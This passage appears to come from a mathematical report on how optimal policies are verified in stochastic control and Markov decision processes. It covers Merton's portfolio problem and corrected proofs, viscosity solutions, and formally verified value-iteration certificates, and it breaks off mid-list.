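For R > 1, only (P) is harmless. An investor who runs out of money can consume nothing afterwards and so has a payoff of −∞, which cannot violate an upper bound.

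Condition (M) can fail. Kohn verifies a finite-horizon version of Merton's problem using only the fact that the investor cannot anticipate the noise, which does not guarantee (M) for every strategy. In an example by Herdegen and colleagues with R = 2, the investor holds a share X/(1−t) in the stock and consumes all the interest and the expected excess return, so wealth has no drift. The noise term becomes a constant times ∫ e^(−ρt)/(1−t) dW. Its fluctuations grow without limit as t approaches 1, so it is certain to reach the level 1 before time 1. The investor sells the stock at that moment, which fixes the noise term at 1, although it started at zero. The strategy is poor because its shortfall more than cancels the gain in the noise term, but the proof does not cover it because it bounds the two terms separately.

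The 8% strategy in the table violates (T) because wealth shrinks so fast that expected discounted leftover value falls to −∞. (T) can also fail without risk. Biffis and colleagues point out that it fails for an investor who keeps everything in the bank and consumes at a high enough rate. With the numbers above, any rate over 5% is high enough.

In the counterexample with −x², the policy that violated transversality was better than the candidate's, whereas in Merton's problem the strategies that violate it earn −∞. The following argument for this assumes that wealth is worth w(X), which the proof is supposed to establish. If a strategy has a finite reward, the expected utility still to come after time t tends to zero as t grows. The utility still to come cannot exceed what the wealth at time t is worth, so the strategy satisfies (T).

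### The history of the proof

Merton's 1969 paper already describes solutions of the optimality conditions as candidates. It imposes a transversality condition and notes that the infinite-horizon equation has "extraneous" solutions, which this condition and a few others exclude. Biffis and colleagues observe that the constant zero is one such solution for R > 1. With w = 0, the supremum over consumption is zero, which the investor approaches by consuming ever faster but never attains.

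Two years later, *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model* (Merton, 1971) gave explicit solutions for a larger family of utility functions, called HARA. Merton wrote in a footnote that there is "no need to be concerned with uniqueness" because of a theorem that optimal rules satisfy the HJB equation, but that theorem gives only a necessary condition.

Sethi and Taksar (1986), in *A Note on Merton's "Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules"*, showed that part of the result was wrong. The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published Merton's paper, printed the note in 1988. The error affects utilities with a finite slope at zero consumption, such as −1/(C+1), where the investor can survive without consuming. In the market above, with an infinite horizon, Merton's method treats this investor as having an extra 50 units of wealth, because 50 units at 2% interest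 pay 1 a year. The candidate value function is −929/(x+50), with consumption of η(X+50) − 1 and a stock holding of 0.625(X+50).

Both rules fail when wealth reaches zero. At X = 0 the investor would borrow 31 units to buy stock and consume 0.64 a year. Wealth that starts at 100 has about a 22% chance of ever reaching zero, and it can then become negative, which the problem forbids. The candidate's value at zero wealth is −18.6, but if an investor without wealth must consume nothing forever, the correct value is −1/0.03, or −33.3.

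Merton's candidate value function solves the HJB equation at every positive wealth but has the wrong value at zero wealth. Sethi and Taksar note that his formula would be correct for a fictitious problem that permits some negative consumption. Their criticism does not affect constant relative risk aversion utility, C^(1−R)/(1−R), because its marginal utility is infinite at zero consumption.

*Explicit Solution of a General Consumption/Investment Problem* (Karatzas, Lehoczky and colleagues, 1986) contains the first full verification for that case that Herdegen and colleagues know of. In its model, the investor can go bankrupt and receives a final payoff P at that moment. For R > 1 and each P < 0, the same HJB equation has a smooth solution that tends to P as wealth tends to zero, and this solution is the value function of the problem with bankruptcy payoff P. Merton's candidate is the limit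 of these value functions as P goes to −∞. It is also an upper bound for the original problem, because bankruptcy with a finite payoff is never worse than −∞. The construction is long and assumes positive interest and discount rates.

In a 1990 paper on transaction costs, Davis and Norman gave a shorter argument for R > 1. They replaced w(x) with w(x+ζ) for a small ζ > 0, as if the investor had a little extra wealth. This function stays finite as x approaches zero, so the noise and leftover terms are easy to control. It is still an upper bound if r ≥ 0, because it includes interest on ζ that the investor does not receive. Letting ζ shrink to zero gives the result, but only for strategies that keep the share of wealth in the risky asset within fixed bounds.

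Herdegen and colleagues report an error elsewhere in that paper. Davis and Norman argue that a bounded risky share makes the noise term for the original w a martingale, even when R > 1. Herdegen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the investor keeps all their wealth in the stock but consumes faster and faster as a deadline approaches. Wealth falls so quickly that the noise term, which contains X^(1−R), behaves like the gambler's fortune. The argument with w(x+ζ) avoids this problem because its noise term is a true martingale for bounded shares. Fleming and Soner's book and Pham's textbook also assume a bounded risky share when treating Merton's problem.

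By then there was less need for a proof through the HJB equation, because the dual method worked for all strategies. It uses the process Y(t) = exp(−rt − λW(t) − ½λ²t), with λ = (μ−r)/σ, which converts future consumption into a price today. Any strategy that keeps wealth non-negative satisfies E[∫ Y·C dt] ≤ x. Utility is concave, so

U(C) ≤ U(Ĉ) + U′(Ĉ)·(C − Ĉ).

For the candidate, e^(−ρt)U′(Ĉ) is a constant multiple of Y, and Ĉ uses the whole budget x. Multiplying the inequality by e^(−ρt), integrating and taking expectations shows that no strategy gives higher expected discounted utility than the candidate. This argument needs no transversality condition, but it relies on the investor being able to trade every source of risk. Herdegen and colleagues say the method becomes more involved for recursive utilities and does not cover all their parameter values.

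Their own proof keeps the HJB equation and changes the perturbation. Imagine a benefactor who invests a small amount ε by the candidate's rule and gives the investor the resulting consumption. The investor's wealth and the benefactor's fund together behave like the wealth of one investor who starts with x + ε, so the drift of M still cannot be positive. All three conditions now hold. Combined wealth stays positive because the fund does. The investor's consumption and wealth can only add to M, so M never falls below what the fund alone would produce, which is a well-behaved martingale, and this makes the noise term a supermartingale. The leftover is likewise no worse than the fund's, which tends to zero. So for any strategy,

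J(C) ≤ J(C + gift) ≤ w(x + ε).

With R = 2 and a gift worth 0.1% of wealth, the bound is within 0.1% of w(x). Letting ε shrink to zero completes the proof. The proof covers every case with η > 0, whatever the signs of the interest and discount rates. With the numbers above, the condition η > 0 allows a discount rate as low as −3.56%, whereas Merton's 1969 conditions require a positive discount rate for R > 1.

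Biffis and colleagues avoid transversality for R > 1 by starting from the value function itself. They first show that V* is finite and not zero, which rules out the zero solution, and that by scaling it has the form A·x^(1−R)/(1−R) for some constant A > 0. They then prove that V* satisfies the HJB equation, which determines A. Finally, they show that the candidate policy attains V*, a step they call "half-verification". The leftover term is negative for R > 1, so they can drop it and keep the inequality they need. However, the method requires the dynamic programming principle. It also depends on scaling to reduce an unknown function to one unknown number, so it does not carry over directly to utilities such as −1/(C+1).

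The introduction to the 2025 paper says that Herdegen and colleagues also work within a subset of admissible strategies, those for which transversality holds. This is true only of a preliminary theorem in the 2021 paper, which assumes (P), (M) and (T) to show where the difficulties lie. The final theorem and its corollary start from an arbitrary admissible strategy and prove the three conditions for the perturbed problem, so the result covers all admissible strategies, as the 2021 paper claims. The 2025 paper has the narrower class of admissible strategies, because it requires consumption and the squared stock holding to have finite expected integrals over every finite period, while Herdegen and colleagues only require the wealth equation to make sense along each path.

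## How is optimality verified when the value function is not smooth?

Itô's formula requires one derivative in time and two in the state, and many value functions do not have them. Suppose a point moves without noise inside the interval (−1, 1) at a speed of at most 1, and the reward is −1 per unit of time until it exits. The best policy is to move toward the nearer end, so V*(x) = |x| − 1. This function has a kink at zero, where the best action switches from left to right.

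Kinks of this kind appear wherever two plans are equally good. A wall in the agent's way produces them, because the best route may pass it on either side. Limits on the reward also produce them. If the final reward is min(X(T), 1) and the agent can move right at speed at most 1, then V*(t,x) = min(x + T − t, 1), which has a kink where the agent can only just reach 1 by time T.

Noise rounds off kinks. If the exit problem has noise of constant size s, its value function is

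V(x) = |x| − 1 + ½s²(e^(−2|x|/s²) − e^(−2/s²)),

which has two continuous derivatives. With s = 0.5 the average exit time from zero is 0.875 instead of 1. As s shrinks to zero, V tends to |x| − 1 and the kink returns. Noise that vanishes at some states, or acts only in some directions, may therefore leave kinks in place.

### Why "almost everywhere" is not enough

The HJB equation of the noiseless exit problem is |V′| = 1, with V = 0 at both ends. No function that is differentiable everywhere solves it, because a function with equal values at both ends has slope zero somewhere in between. V* satisfies the equation everywhere except at zero. So do infinitely many sawtooth functions, except at the tips of their teeth. One of them is

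w(x) = −min(|x|, 1 − |x|),

which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and falls to −½ halfway between.

The policy derived from w moves uphill. Starting at 0.3, where w predicts a reward of −0.3, it moves left to zero and stays there forever, so its reward is −∞. Moving right would earn −0.7. The equation fails at only three points, but the state spends nearly all its time at one of them. A sawtooth with enough small teeth comes arbitrarily close to the zero function, which implies an immediate exit from every state. A test at randomly drawn states would find no error in any of these functions, and a neural network with kinks can represent them exactly.

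The weaker condition remains insufficient when the state is noisy. If the state is pure Brownian motion with no actions to choose, and the reward is still −1 per unit of time, the equation becomes ½V″ = 1 and the correct value is x² − 1. But for any number c, the function x² − 1 + c(1 − |x|) also has the right end values and satisfies the equation everywhere except at zero. The kink at zero matters even though Brownian motion spends a total of zero time there, because the version of Itô's formula for |X| has an extra term that grows when the path visits zero.

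### Viscosity solutions

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in the early 1980s. The name refers to the method of adding a small noise term, which resembles viscosity in a fluid, and letting it shrink. The definition replaces the missing derivatives of w with those of smooth functions that touch w, and it needs no added noise.

A smooth function φ touches w from below at a point if φ = w there and φ ≤ w nearby. It touches from above if φ ≥ w nearby. For a continuous function w and the reward convention used here:

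- w is a viscosity supersolution if ∂ₜφ + supₐ { f + Lᵃφ } ≤ 0 at every point where a smooth φ touches w from below.
- w is a viscosity subsolution if ∂ₜφ + supₐ { f + Lᵃφ } ≥ 0 at every point where a smooth φ touches w from above.
- w is a viscosity solution if it is both.

At points where w is smooth, it can serve as its own test function, and the two inequalities together give the HJB equation. The inequalities hold automatically at any point where no smooth function touches w.

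In the exit problem, the expression in both conditions is |φ′| − 1. At the kink of V*(x) = |x| − 1, the smooth functions that touch from below have slopes between −1 and 1, so the supersolution condition holds. No smooth function touches the kink from above, so the subsolution condition holds automatically. V* is therefore a viscosity solution. The sawtooth w has an upward-pointing tip at zero, where the constant function φ = 0 touches it from above. There |φ′| − 1 = −1, so w is not a subsolution. Every sawtooth other than V* has such a tip, because without one the slope can change only once, from −1 to 1.

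All the sawteeth are supersolutions, however, and all are valid upper bounds on V*. The supersolution condition corresponds to the first half of the verification theorem. The sawteeth fail the other condition, and no policy attains their values.

Most papers on this subject minimise costs, so this report restates their results in terms of rewards. This changes the sign of every function and swaps "above" and "below".

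### The comparison principle

A comparison principle for a particular equation is a theorem that if u is a viscosity subsolution, v is a viscosity supersolution, and u ≤ v at the final time and on any boundary, then u ≤ v everywhere. The theorem usually also requires a limit on how fast u and v grow.

The idea is simplest for smooth functions and the discounted equation ρV = supₐ { f + LᵃV }. Suppose u − v has its maximum at x. There the slopes of u and v agree and u″ ≤ v″, so Lᵃu ≤ Lᵃv for every action. Hence

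ρu(x) ≤ supₐ { f + Lᵃu } ≤ supₐ { f + Lᵃv } ≤ ρv(x),

and u − v is at most zero at its maximum. Without derivatives, the standard proof maximises u(x) − v(y) − (x−y)²/(2ε) over pairs of points. The quadratic term supplies a parabola touching u from above and another touching v from below, with equal slopes. For problems without noise this is enough. With noise the second derivatives matter too, and those of the two parabolas are in the wrong order: 1/ε for u and −1/ε for v. Robert Jensen found a way round this in 1988.

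The dynamic programming principle shows that V* is a viscosity solution. Suppose a candidate is also a viscosity solution with the same final and boundary values, and both functions belong to the class that the comparison principle covers. Then the candidate equals V*, because each function is both a subsolution and a supersolution. This proof does not require applying Itô's formula to the candidate along every admissible path.

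The growth limits and boundary values still need checking. Every smooth solution of the HJB equation is also a viscosity solution, so the functions 0 and −x² from the undiscounted counterexample are both viscosity solutions of the same equation. A comparison principle therefore cannot hold for any class of functions that contains both.

### Squeezing the value function

This proof still relies on the dynamic programming principle. Bayraktar and Sîrbu (2012), in *Stochastic Perron's Method for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, avoid it, remarking that its probabilistic proof is "often incomplete". To keep the notation short they consider only a final reward g, and they define two classes of continuous functions:

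- A lower function v satisfies v(T,x) ≤ g(x), and from every start some policy keeps v(t,X) from falling on average. That policy earns at least v, so v ≤ V*.
- An upper function v satisfies v(T,x) ≥ g(x), and v(t,X) does not rise on average under any policy. So v ≥ V*.

Bayraktar and Sîrbu call lower functions stochastic subsolutions and upper functions stochastic supersolutions. Let v⁻ be the supremum of all lower functions and v⁺ the infimum of all upper functions, so that v⁻ ≤ V* ≤ v⁺. Bayraktar and Sîrbu prove that v⁻ is a viscosity supersolution and v⁺ a viscosity subsolution. The comparison principle then gives v⁺ ≤ v⁻, so all three functions are equal.

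To see why v⁻ is a supersolution, suppose it is not. Then some smooth φ touches it from below at a point near which a fixed action makes φ(t,X) rise on average. Raise φ slightly, take a lower function very close to v⁻, and replace it by φ wherever φ is larger. The result is again a lower function, because the agent can take the fixed action until the state leaves a small ball and then follow the policy of the old function. But the new function exceeds v⁻ at the point of contact, which is impossible. Itô's formula is applied only to φ inside a small ball, where φ is bounded, so the trouble with local martingales does not arise.

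The method derives the dynamic programming principle and also handles problems in which V* jumps at the final time. For example, let dX = a dW, where the agent can choose any number a, and let the final reward be g(X(T)) = min(|X(T)|, 1). Just before T, an agent at zero can choose a very large a and finish with |X(T)| > 1 with probability close to 1. So V*(t,0) = 1 for every t < T, although g(0) = 0. Bayraktar and Sîrbu show how to replace g with the correct limiting value in such problems.

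*Stochastic Perron's method for optimal control problems with state constraints* (2014) applies the method to problems where the agent must keep the state inside a given region. The set of admissible policies is then so complicated that no direct proof of the dynamic programming principle is available. Roughly, uniqueness holds if every boundary point has an action that switches off the noise and steers the state inwards.

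### Certifying a policy

The squeezing argument identifies V* but does not say which policy attains it. Zhou, Yong and Li addressed that problem in *Stochastic Verification Theorems within the Framework of Viscosity Solutions*, published in 1997. Let X be the state under the policy being tested. Suppose that at almost every time there are numbers q, p and P, chosen without knowledge of future noise, such that a smooth φ with

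∂ₜφ = q, ∂ₓφ = p, ∂ₓₓφ = P

touches V* from below at (t, X(t)). The set of all such triples is the subdifferential of V* at that point. The policy is optimal if

E[ ∫ (q + f + bp + ½s²P) dt ] ≥ 0.

V* is a supersolution, so the integrand is never positive. The condition therefore forces it to be zero, which means the action attains the supremum with q, p and P in place of the derivatives. To build an optimal policy, one picks such an action at every state and then checks that the closed-loop equation has a solution.

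At the kink of the exit problem, q = P = 0 and p can be any slope between −1 and 1. The integrand is −1 + ap, which is zero only when a = p = 1 or a = p = −1, so the test accepts leaving in either direction and rejects staying put.

Functions that touch the value function from above cannot be used to verify optimality. Such a function can have an arbitrarily large second derivative, so whenever there is noise, the verification integral can be made positive for a bad policy, including one that does nothing. Zhou (1995), in *New stochastic verification theorems*, claimed that any point of the superdifferential or subdifferential could replace the derivatives. Chen and Lü (2022), in *Stochastic Verification Theorem for Infinite Dimensional Stochastic Control Systems*, note that only one of the two versions is true, even when the state is a single number.

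The test can also fail to certify an optimal policy. In the problem with final reward min(X(T), 1), an agent that can only just reach 1 by time T must move right at full speed. Its path then follows the kink in the value function until time T. Because the kink points upwards, no smooth function touches the value function from below there, so the subdifferential is empty at every moment along the path.

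### A proof corrected twice

In 2005, Gozzi, Święch and Zhou published a corrected proof of the 1997 theorem. That proof also needed a correction, which they published five years later in a three-page note (Gozzi, Swiech and Zhou (2010), in *Erratum*).

Let G(t) be the expected value of V*(t,X(t)) under the policy being tested. Because φ touches V* from below, G's rate of change is at least E[q + bp + ½s²P] at almost every time. The delicate step is integrating this lower bound to bound the total change in G, which is invalid for a general continuous function. For example, the negative of the Cantor function is continuous and has slope zero at almost every point of [0, 1], yet it falls from 0 to −1.

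A lemma that Zhang proves excludes this behaviour if the quotients (G(t+h) − G(t))/h stay above some integrable function for all small h. The usual assumptions on b, s and the rewards do not guarantee such a bound. They imply only that V* changes by at most a multiple of √h in a time h, so the quotients might be as low as −1/√h. Zhang therefore adds two conditions, which for rewards read:

1. V*(t+h,x) − V*(t,x) ≥ −C(1 + |x|ᵐ)h for some constants C and m.
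2. V*(t,x) + C₀x² is convex in x for some constant C₀, the same at all times. Such a function is called semiconvex.

Condition 1 limits the loss from the passage of time. Condition 2 gives V*(t,y) ≥ V*(t,x) + p(y−x) − C₀(y−x)² for some slope p. Over a time h, the state's average displacement and average squared displacement are both of order h, so the quotients stay bounded below.

Successive statements of the theorem suggest that this step caused the trouble. The version Gozzi and Russo quoted in 2006 requires only that the candidate be a continuous viscosity solution. Zhang's 2010 version adds the two conditions. Luo and colleagues require a semiconvex solution and assume the integrable bound, and *Stochastic Verification Theorems for Stochastic Control Problems of Reflected FBSDEs* also assumes such a bound. It is less clear which of the two corrections dealt with which condition.

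The extra conditions exclude some problems. Chen and Lü point out that with noise, the rate at which V* changes over time may be unbounded even if all the functions in the problem are smooth. Their theorem assumes that the rate is bounded away from the final time, and they give conditions under which this assumption holds.

The original proof went uncorrected for eight years and its replacement for five, in a part of the theory whose purpose is to check other results. In another such case, Gozzi and Masiero (2021) published *Errata*, six pages of corrections to two papers on control with delayed effects, the second of which contains the verification theorem.

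### Using partial smoothness

If the action does not affect the noise, the term ½s²∂ₓₓw is the same for every action. The best action and the shortfall in the gap identity then depend on w only through its first derivative. Gozzi and Russo use this to prove a verification theorem for candidates that are continuous in time and have one continuous derivative in the state. They assume that the candidate is a limit of smooth solutions to nearby problems, and that either the noise is strong enough relative to the control or an extra convergence condition holds. Their theorem does not require finding the processes q and P.

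Their example is a firm that builds up goodwill X by advertising at a rate a ≥ 0:

dX = (−αX + a) dt + βX dW.

Suppose the advertising cost is a^(3/2) and the final reward is X^(3/2) for positive X. Then, for suitable constants α and β, the value for x > 0 is A(t)x^(3/2) and the optimal policy is a = A(t)²x. As x tends to zero, the slope of the value function also tends to zero, but its second derivative becomes infinite. This is possible because the noise vanishes at x = 0.

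De Feo (2025), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Measurable Coefficients and Applications*, studies a discounted, infinite-horizon problem in which the action can affect the noise, and the drift and running reward can be discontinuous in the state. The main requirement is that the noise never vanishes. The full result also requires that the drift, noise and reward are bounded, that the noise varies continuously with the state, and that some action always attains the supremum.

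Under these assumptions, a suitable kind of viscosity solution has second derivatives and satisfies the HJB equation almost everywhere. That is enough for verification here because functions in this class cannot have a kink like the one in c(1 − |x|), and the noise ensures that the state spends no time in the set where derivatives are missing. An optimal feedback policy exists, even without assuming semiconvexity. De Feo also reverses the usual order of the argument by first using the verification theorem to show that every solution of at most polynomial growth equals V*, and then deducing uniqueness from that.

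The state may also be a function, such as the temperature along a rod that the agent heats only at its ends. Noise in such systems seldom smooths the value function in every direction. In *Lifting and partial smoothing for stationary HJB equations and related control problems*, Bolli and Gozzi (2026) require smoothing only in the directions in which the action can push the state. Their state equation is linear, the action is bounded and affects only the drift, and the running reward is the sum of a function of the state and a function of the action.

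Bolli and Gozzi prove that an integral form of the HJB equation has a unique solution with derivatives in those directions, and obtain a verification theorem and optimal feedback policies for an infinite horizon. Earlier work with the same method covered only finite horizons. The existence proof repeatedly applies a map that is a contraction only if the discount rate is large enough. The theory therefore covers agents that discount the future heavily, and the case of an arbitrary positive discount rate remains open.

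## What is the verification step in a Markov decision process, and can a machine check it?

With finitely many states and actions, most hypotheses of the verification theorem hold automatically. The candidate value function doesn't need to be differentiable, some action always attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, and any rule for choosing actions produces a well-defined process. The remaining condition, on leftover value, holds because of discounting. This is why most reinforcement learning texts never mention a verification step.

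### Discounting removes the leftover

Suppose that w solves the Bellman equation. As in continuous time, define the shortfall of action a in state x as

δ(x,a) = w(x) − r(x,a) − γ Σ P(y|x,a) w(y).

Under any policy π, w(x) therefore equals the expected sum of the first reward, the first shortfall and γw(X₁). Expanding w(X₁) in the same way, and continuing for N steps, gives

w(x) = E[ Σ γⁿ r(Xₙ,aₙ) ] + E[ Σ γⁿ δ(Xₙ,aₙ) ] + γᴺ E[ w(X_N) ],

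where both sums run from n = 0 to N−1. If |w| never exceeds some constant C, the last term is at most γᴺC in size and tends to zero. With γ = 0.99 and C = 100, it is below 0.01 after about 920 steps. In the limit,

w(x) − J(x;π) = E[ Σ γⁿ δ(Xₙ,aₙ) ].

Shortfalls are never negative, so the right side is at least zero for every policy, and it is zero for a policy that always takes a maximising action. This proves both halves of the verification theorem, so w = V*.

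The formula is the gap identity in discrete time. In reinforcement learning it is known as the performance difference lemma, usually stated for two policies. Let V^π be the value of policy π, and let A(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ P(y|x,a) V^π(y) − V^π(x) be the advantage of taking a once and then returning to π. For any other policy π′,

J(x;π′) − J(x;π) = E[ Σ γⁿ A(Xₙ,aₙ) ],

where the states and actions are those of π′. So someone who knows only V^π, and not V*, needs the advantages in the states that a better policy would visit.

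Textbooks usually reach the same conclusion by showing that the Bellman operator B is a contraction. This operator maps a function w to Bw, the right side of the Bellman equation as a function of x. If the largest difference between two bounded functions w and v is c, their expected values at the next state differ by at most c. Discounting reduces this bound to γc, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Bw and Bv therefore differ by at most γc, which makes B a contraction because γ < 1. If w and v both solve the equation, then Bw = w and Bv = v, so c ≤ γc, which means c = 0 and the two solutions are equal. Since V* is a bounded solution, any bounded candidate that solves the equation is V*, and no separate verification seems necessary.

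In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler (2025) proved these facts in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every inference. The proofs follow a standard textbook by Martin Puterman. For one variant of value iteration, Puterman's convergence proof assumes without justification that a single policy attains the maximum at all states, and Schäffeler supplied the missing construction.

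With infinitely many states, w may be unbounded, and an unbounded solution of the Bellman equation need not equal V*. Suppose the state doubles at every step, there are no rewards, and γ = ½. Then V* = 0, but w(x) = x also satisfies w(x) = ½w(2x). Its discounted leftover value after n steps, (½)ⁿw(2ⁿx), equals x for every n, so it doesn't shrink to zero.

### Waiting forever

Many reliability questions, such as how likely a network is to eventually deliver a file, involve no discounting. Such a question becomes a control problem when the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches a goal and nothing otherwise. The objective is then the probability of reaching the goal.

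Suppose that a state offers two actions. "Wait" leaves the state unchanged. "Go" reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. If x is the candidate value of the state, the Bellman equation is

x = max(x, 0.5).

Every x from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation, although the true value is 0.5. At x = 0.9, the only maximising action is to wait, which never reaches the goal. Even the correct value does not identify a good policy, because both actions attain the maximum at x = 0.5. An agent that waits forever therefore satisfies the equation at every step but reaches the goal with probability zero.

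A discount factor of 0.99 removes both problems. The equation becomes x = max(0.99x, 0.5), whose only solution is 0.5, and waiting one step before going is worth only 0.495.

All the spurious solutions in the example are too high. In every finite problem of this kind, the vector of best reachability probabilities is the least solution of the Bellman equation, just as the correct option value was the smallest non-negative solution in the earlier stochastic volatility models. The first half of the verification theorem still holds, because w is never negative and so dropping the leftover term from the N-step identity gives J ≤ w. The second half fails because the proposed policy may achieve a value less than w.

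### Thrifty and equalizing policies

Set γ = 1 and w = V* in the N-step identity, and count V* as zero once the agent has reached the goal and received its reward. Letting N grow gives

V*(x) − J(x;π) = E[ Σ δ(Xₙ,aₙ) ] + lim E[ V*(X_N) ].

A policy can lose reward by taking actions that lower the best attainable total, or by preserving that total without ever collecting it. A policy is *thrifty* if the first term is zero and *equalizing* if the second is zero, and it is optimal if and only if it is both. An action with zero shortfall *conserves* V*. In the example, waiting forever is thrifty but not equalizing, because the leftover value stays at 0.5. If the state had a third action that reached the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise led to the dead end, taking it would be equalizing but not thrifty.

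The pair of conditions goes back to a 1965 book on gambling by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) adapts it to an agent that must reach a target before leaving a safe region, such as an aircraft that must land without a collision. The paper also proves that a fixed rule is optimal if it takes a maximising action in every state. That theorem assumes that every policy whose choices depend only on the time and the current state eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe region.

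*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) applies the same characterisation to processes with infinitely many states and to payoffs that depend on long-run behaviour. The result comes from a 1996 book by Maitra and Sudderth. In the continuous-time games of *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), every policy is equalizing, so only thriftiness needs checking.

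The equalizing condition is the second half of the transversality condition, which concerns the proposed policy's leftover. The first half, which the candidate −x² did not satisfy, holds automatically when rewards are non-negative.

### What an approximate solution guarantees

Algorithms often stop before they reach an exact solution. With discounting, the contraction property turns the remaining error in the equation into a bound on the error in the value. Let e be the largest Bellman residual, the maximum of |Bw(x) − w(x)| over all states, and let D be the largest difference between w and V*. Since V* = BV*,

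D ≤ max |w − Bw| + max |Bw − BV*| ≤ e + γD,

and so D ≤ e/(1−γ).

Now let π be the greedy policy, which takes an action that attains the maximum in Bw at every state. The value of this policy satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which π chooses the action. Since π attains the maximum in Bw, the same argument shows that V^π is also within e/(1−γ) of w. Applying the operators once more shows that V* and V^π are both within γe/(1−γ) of Bw. The policy's loss is therefore at most

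2γe/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a residual of e = 0.01, the function is within 1 of V* and the policy loses at most 1.98. These errors may be acceptable if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the discounted total can then be as high as 100. But the two bounds are 100 and 198 times the residual, and they are large multiples of it whenever γ is close to 1, because a small error can recur at every step.

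The bound on the loss is also essentially the best possible. Suppose that an agent in state S can stay for no reward or move to state T for a reward of 1.97, then remain there with no further reward. Let w(S) = 1 and w(T) = −1. Staying scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and moving scores 1.97 − 0.99 = 0.98, so the greedy policy stays forever and earns nothing, even though the residual is only 0.01 in each state.

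In this example the residuals have opposite signs. If Bw − w lies between l and u at every state, the same reasoning bounds the loss by γ(u−l)/(1−γ). If Bw ≤ w everywhere, we can take u = 0, which halves the bound to 0.99. Adding a constant to w changes neither the bound nor the loss, because it shifts all residuals equally and leaves the greedy policy unchanged.

These bounds require the largest residual over all states, which a program can find by checking every state if there are few enough. For a neural network on a continuous state space, finding it is itself a hard problem. Without discounting, the bounds give no information about the error. In the waiting example, x = 1 has zero residual but is wrong by 0.5.

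### When may value iteration stop?

Value iteration starts from some function and applies B repeatedly. With discounting, the residual bound gives a sound stopping rule. Programs that computed reachability probabilities used a similar rule, stopping when two successive functions were close, but the rule is not justified for that problem.

For example, suppose a system reaches its goal with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The chance of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration from zero gives 10⁻⁷ after one step. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the program stops there and reports a probability of almost zero. No fixed tolerance prevents this error in every system, because the two probabilities can always be smaller.

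Haddad and Monmege described this problem and a fix called interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1 at every state other than the goal and the dead ends. B preserves order, so the true probability always lies between the two results, and the program can stop when they are close. In this example, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2×10⁻⁷, so reaching a tolerance of one in a million takes about 69 million steps.

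In the waiting example, however, the upper sequence starts at 1 and stays there. The method therefore first finds end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever. It merges each one into a single state and deletes the actions that keep the agent inside. Here that removes "wait", and the upper sequence falls to 0.5.

Later algorithms and programs also had errors. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for another sound method omits a detail that matters for only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. An implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

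Kohlen and colleagues proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL and derived an efficient program from the proof. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can widen the interval but cannot exclude the true value. The proof does not guarantee that the rounded bounds converge, though in the experiments they always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The program also does not merge end components. Without this step, the bounds remain correct but may never converge. Kohlen's later *Artifact to the paper "A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline"* (2025) contains a verified pipeline for minimal reachability probabilities that includes this step.

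### Certificates from linear programming

A certifying algorithm is a solver that outputs a certificate along with its result. A much simpler program can check the certificate, so the solver itself does not have to be proved correct. Even if the solver has bugs, a correct checker will reject a false result.

Linear programming provides one kind of certificate for discounted problems. Choose a starting distribution μ and minimise Σ μ(x)w(x) over all functions w that satisfy

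w(x) ≥ r(x,a) + γ Σ P(y|x,a) w(y) for every state x and action a.

Every such w is an upper bound on V*, by the first half of the verification theorem. The dual problem has a variable z(x,a) ≥ 0 for each state and action, which represents the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes a in x. The variables must satisfy

Σₐ z(y,a) = μ(y) + γ Σ P(y|x,a) z(x,a) for every state y,

where the sum on the right runs over all x and a. This balances the visits to y against the starts and arrivals there. The dual maximises Σ z(x,a) r(x,a), the reward of the policy described by z. Combining the constraints gives

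Σ μ(x)w(x) − Σ z(x,a)r(x,a) = Σ z(x,a)·[ w(x) − r(x,a) − γ Σ P(y|x,a)w(y) ].

The right side is never negative. If it is zero, w gives the best attainable reward from the starting distribution, and the policy described by z attains it. This is the gap identity again, with z as the visit counts. For the agent that can move from S to T, the certificate is w(S) = 1.97 and w(T) = 0, with z given by one move out of S and 99 discounted steps in T, and both totals are 1.97.

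Schäffeler built a verified checker for linear-programming solutions from any source and used it in an approximate method for problems with a compact description. The method approximates the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on a few variables, so it can compute the largest residual exactly without visiting every state. That residual bounds the loss of the policy the method finds, though the method does not guarantee in advance that the policy will be good. On models of computer networks, the method handled up to 10¹² states, compared with about 10⁵ for verified methods that list every state.

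Linear programming also yields "Farkas certificates" for reachability. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that these certify a given bound at the initial state, whereas fixed-point certificates bound the probabilities at all states.

### Fixed-point certificates

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates that work for every finite Markov decision process, including those with end components. To certify that no policy reaches the goal from any state s with probability higher than x(s), the solver supplies the vector x and the checker confirms that Bx ≤ x. In the waiting example, 0.5 passes because max(0.5, 0.5) ≤ 0.5, while 0.4 fails because max(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5 > 0.4.

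A lower bound requires more. The reversed inequality x ≤ Bx holds for x = 0.9, since waiting preserves any value. The solver must therefore also supply a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. The goal may have rank 0. The checker looks at actions whose expected next value is at least x(s), and confirms three things:

- x ≤ Bx at every state.
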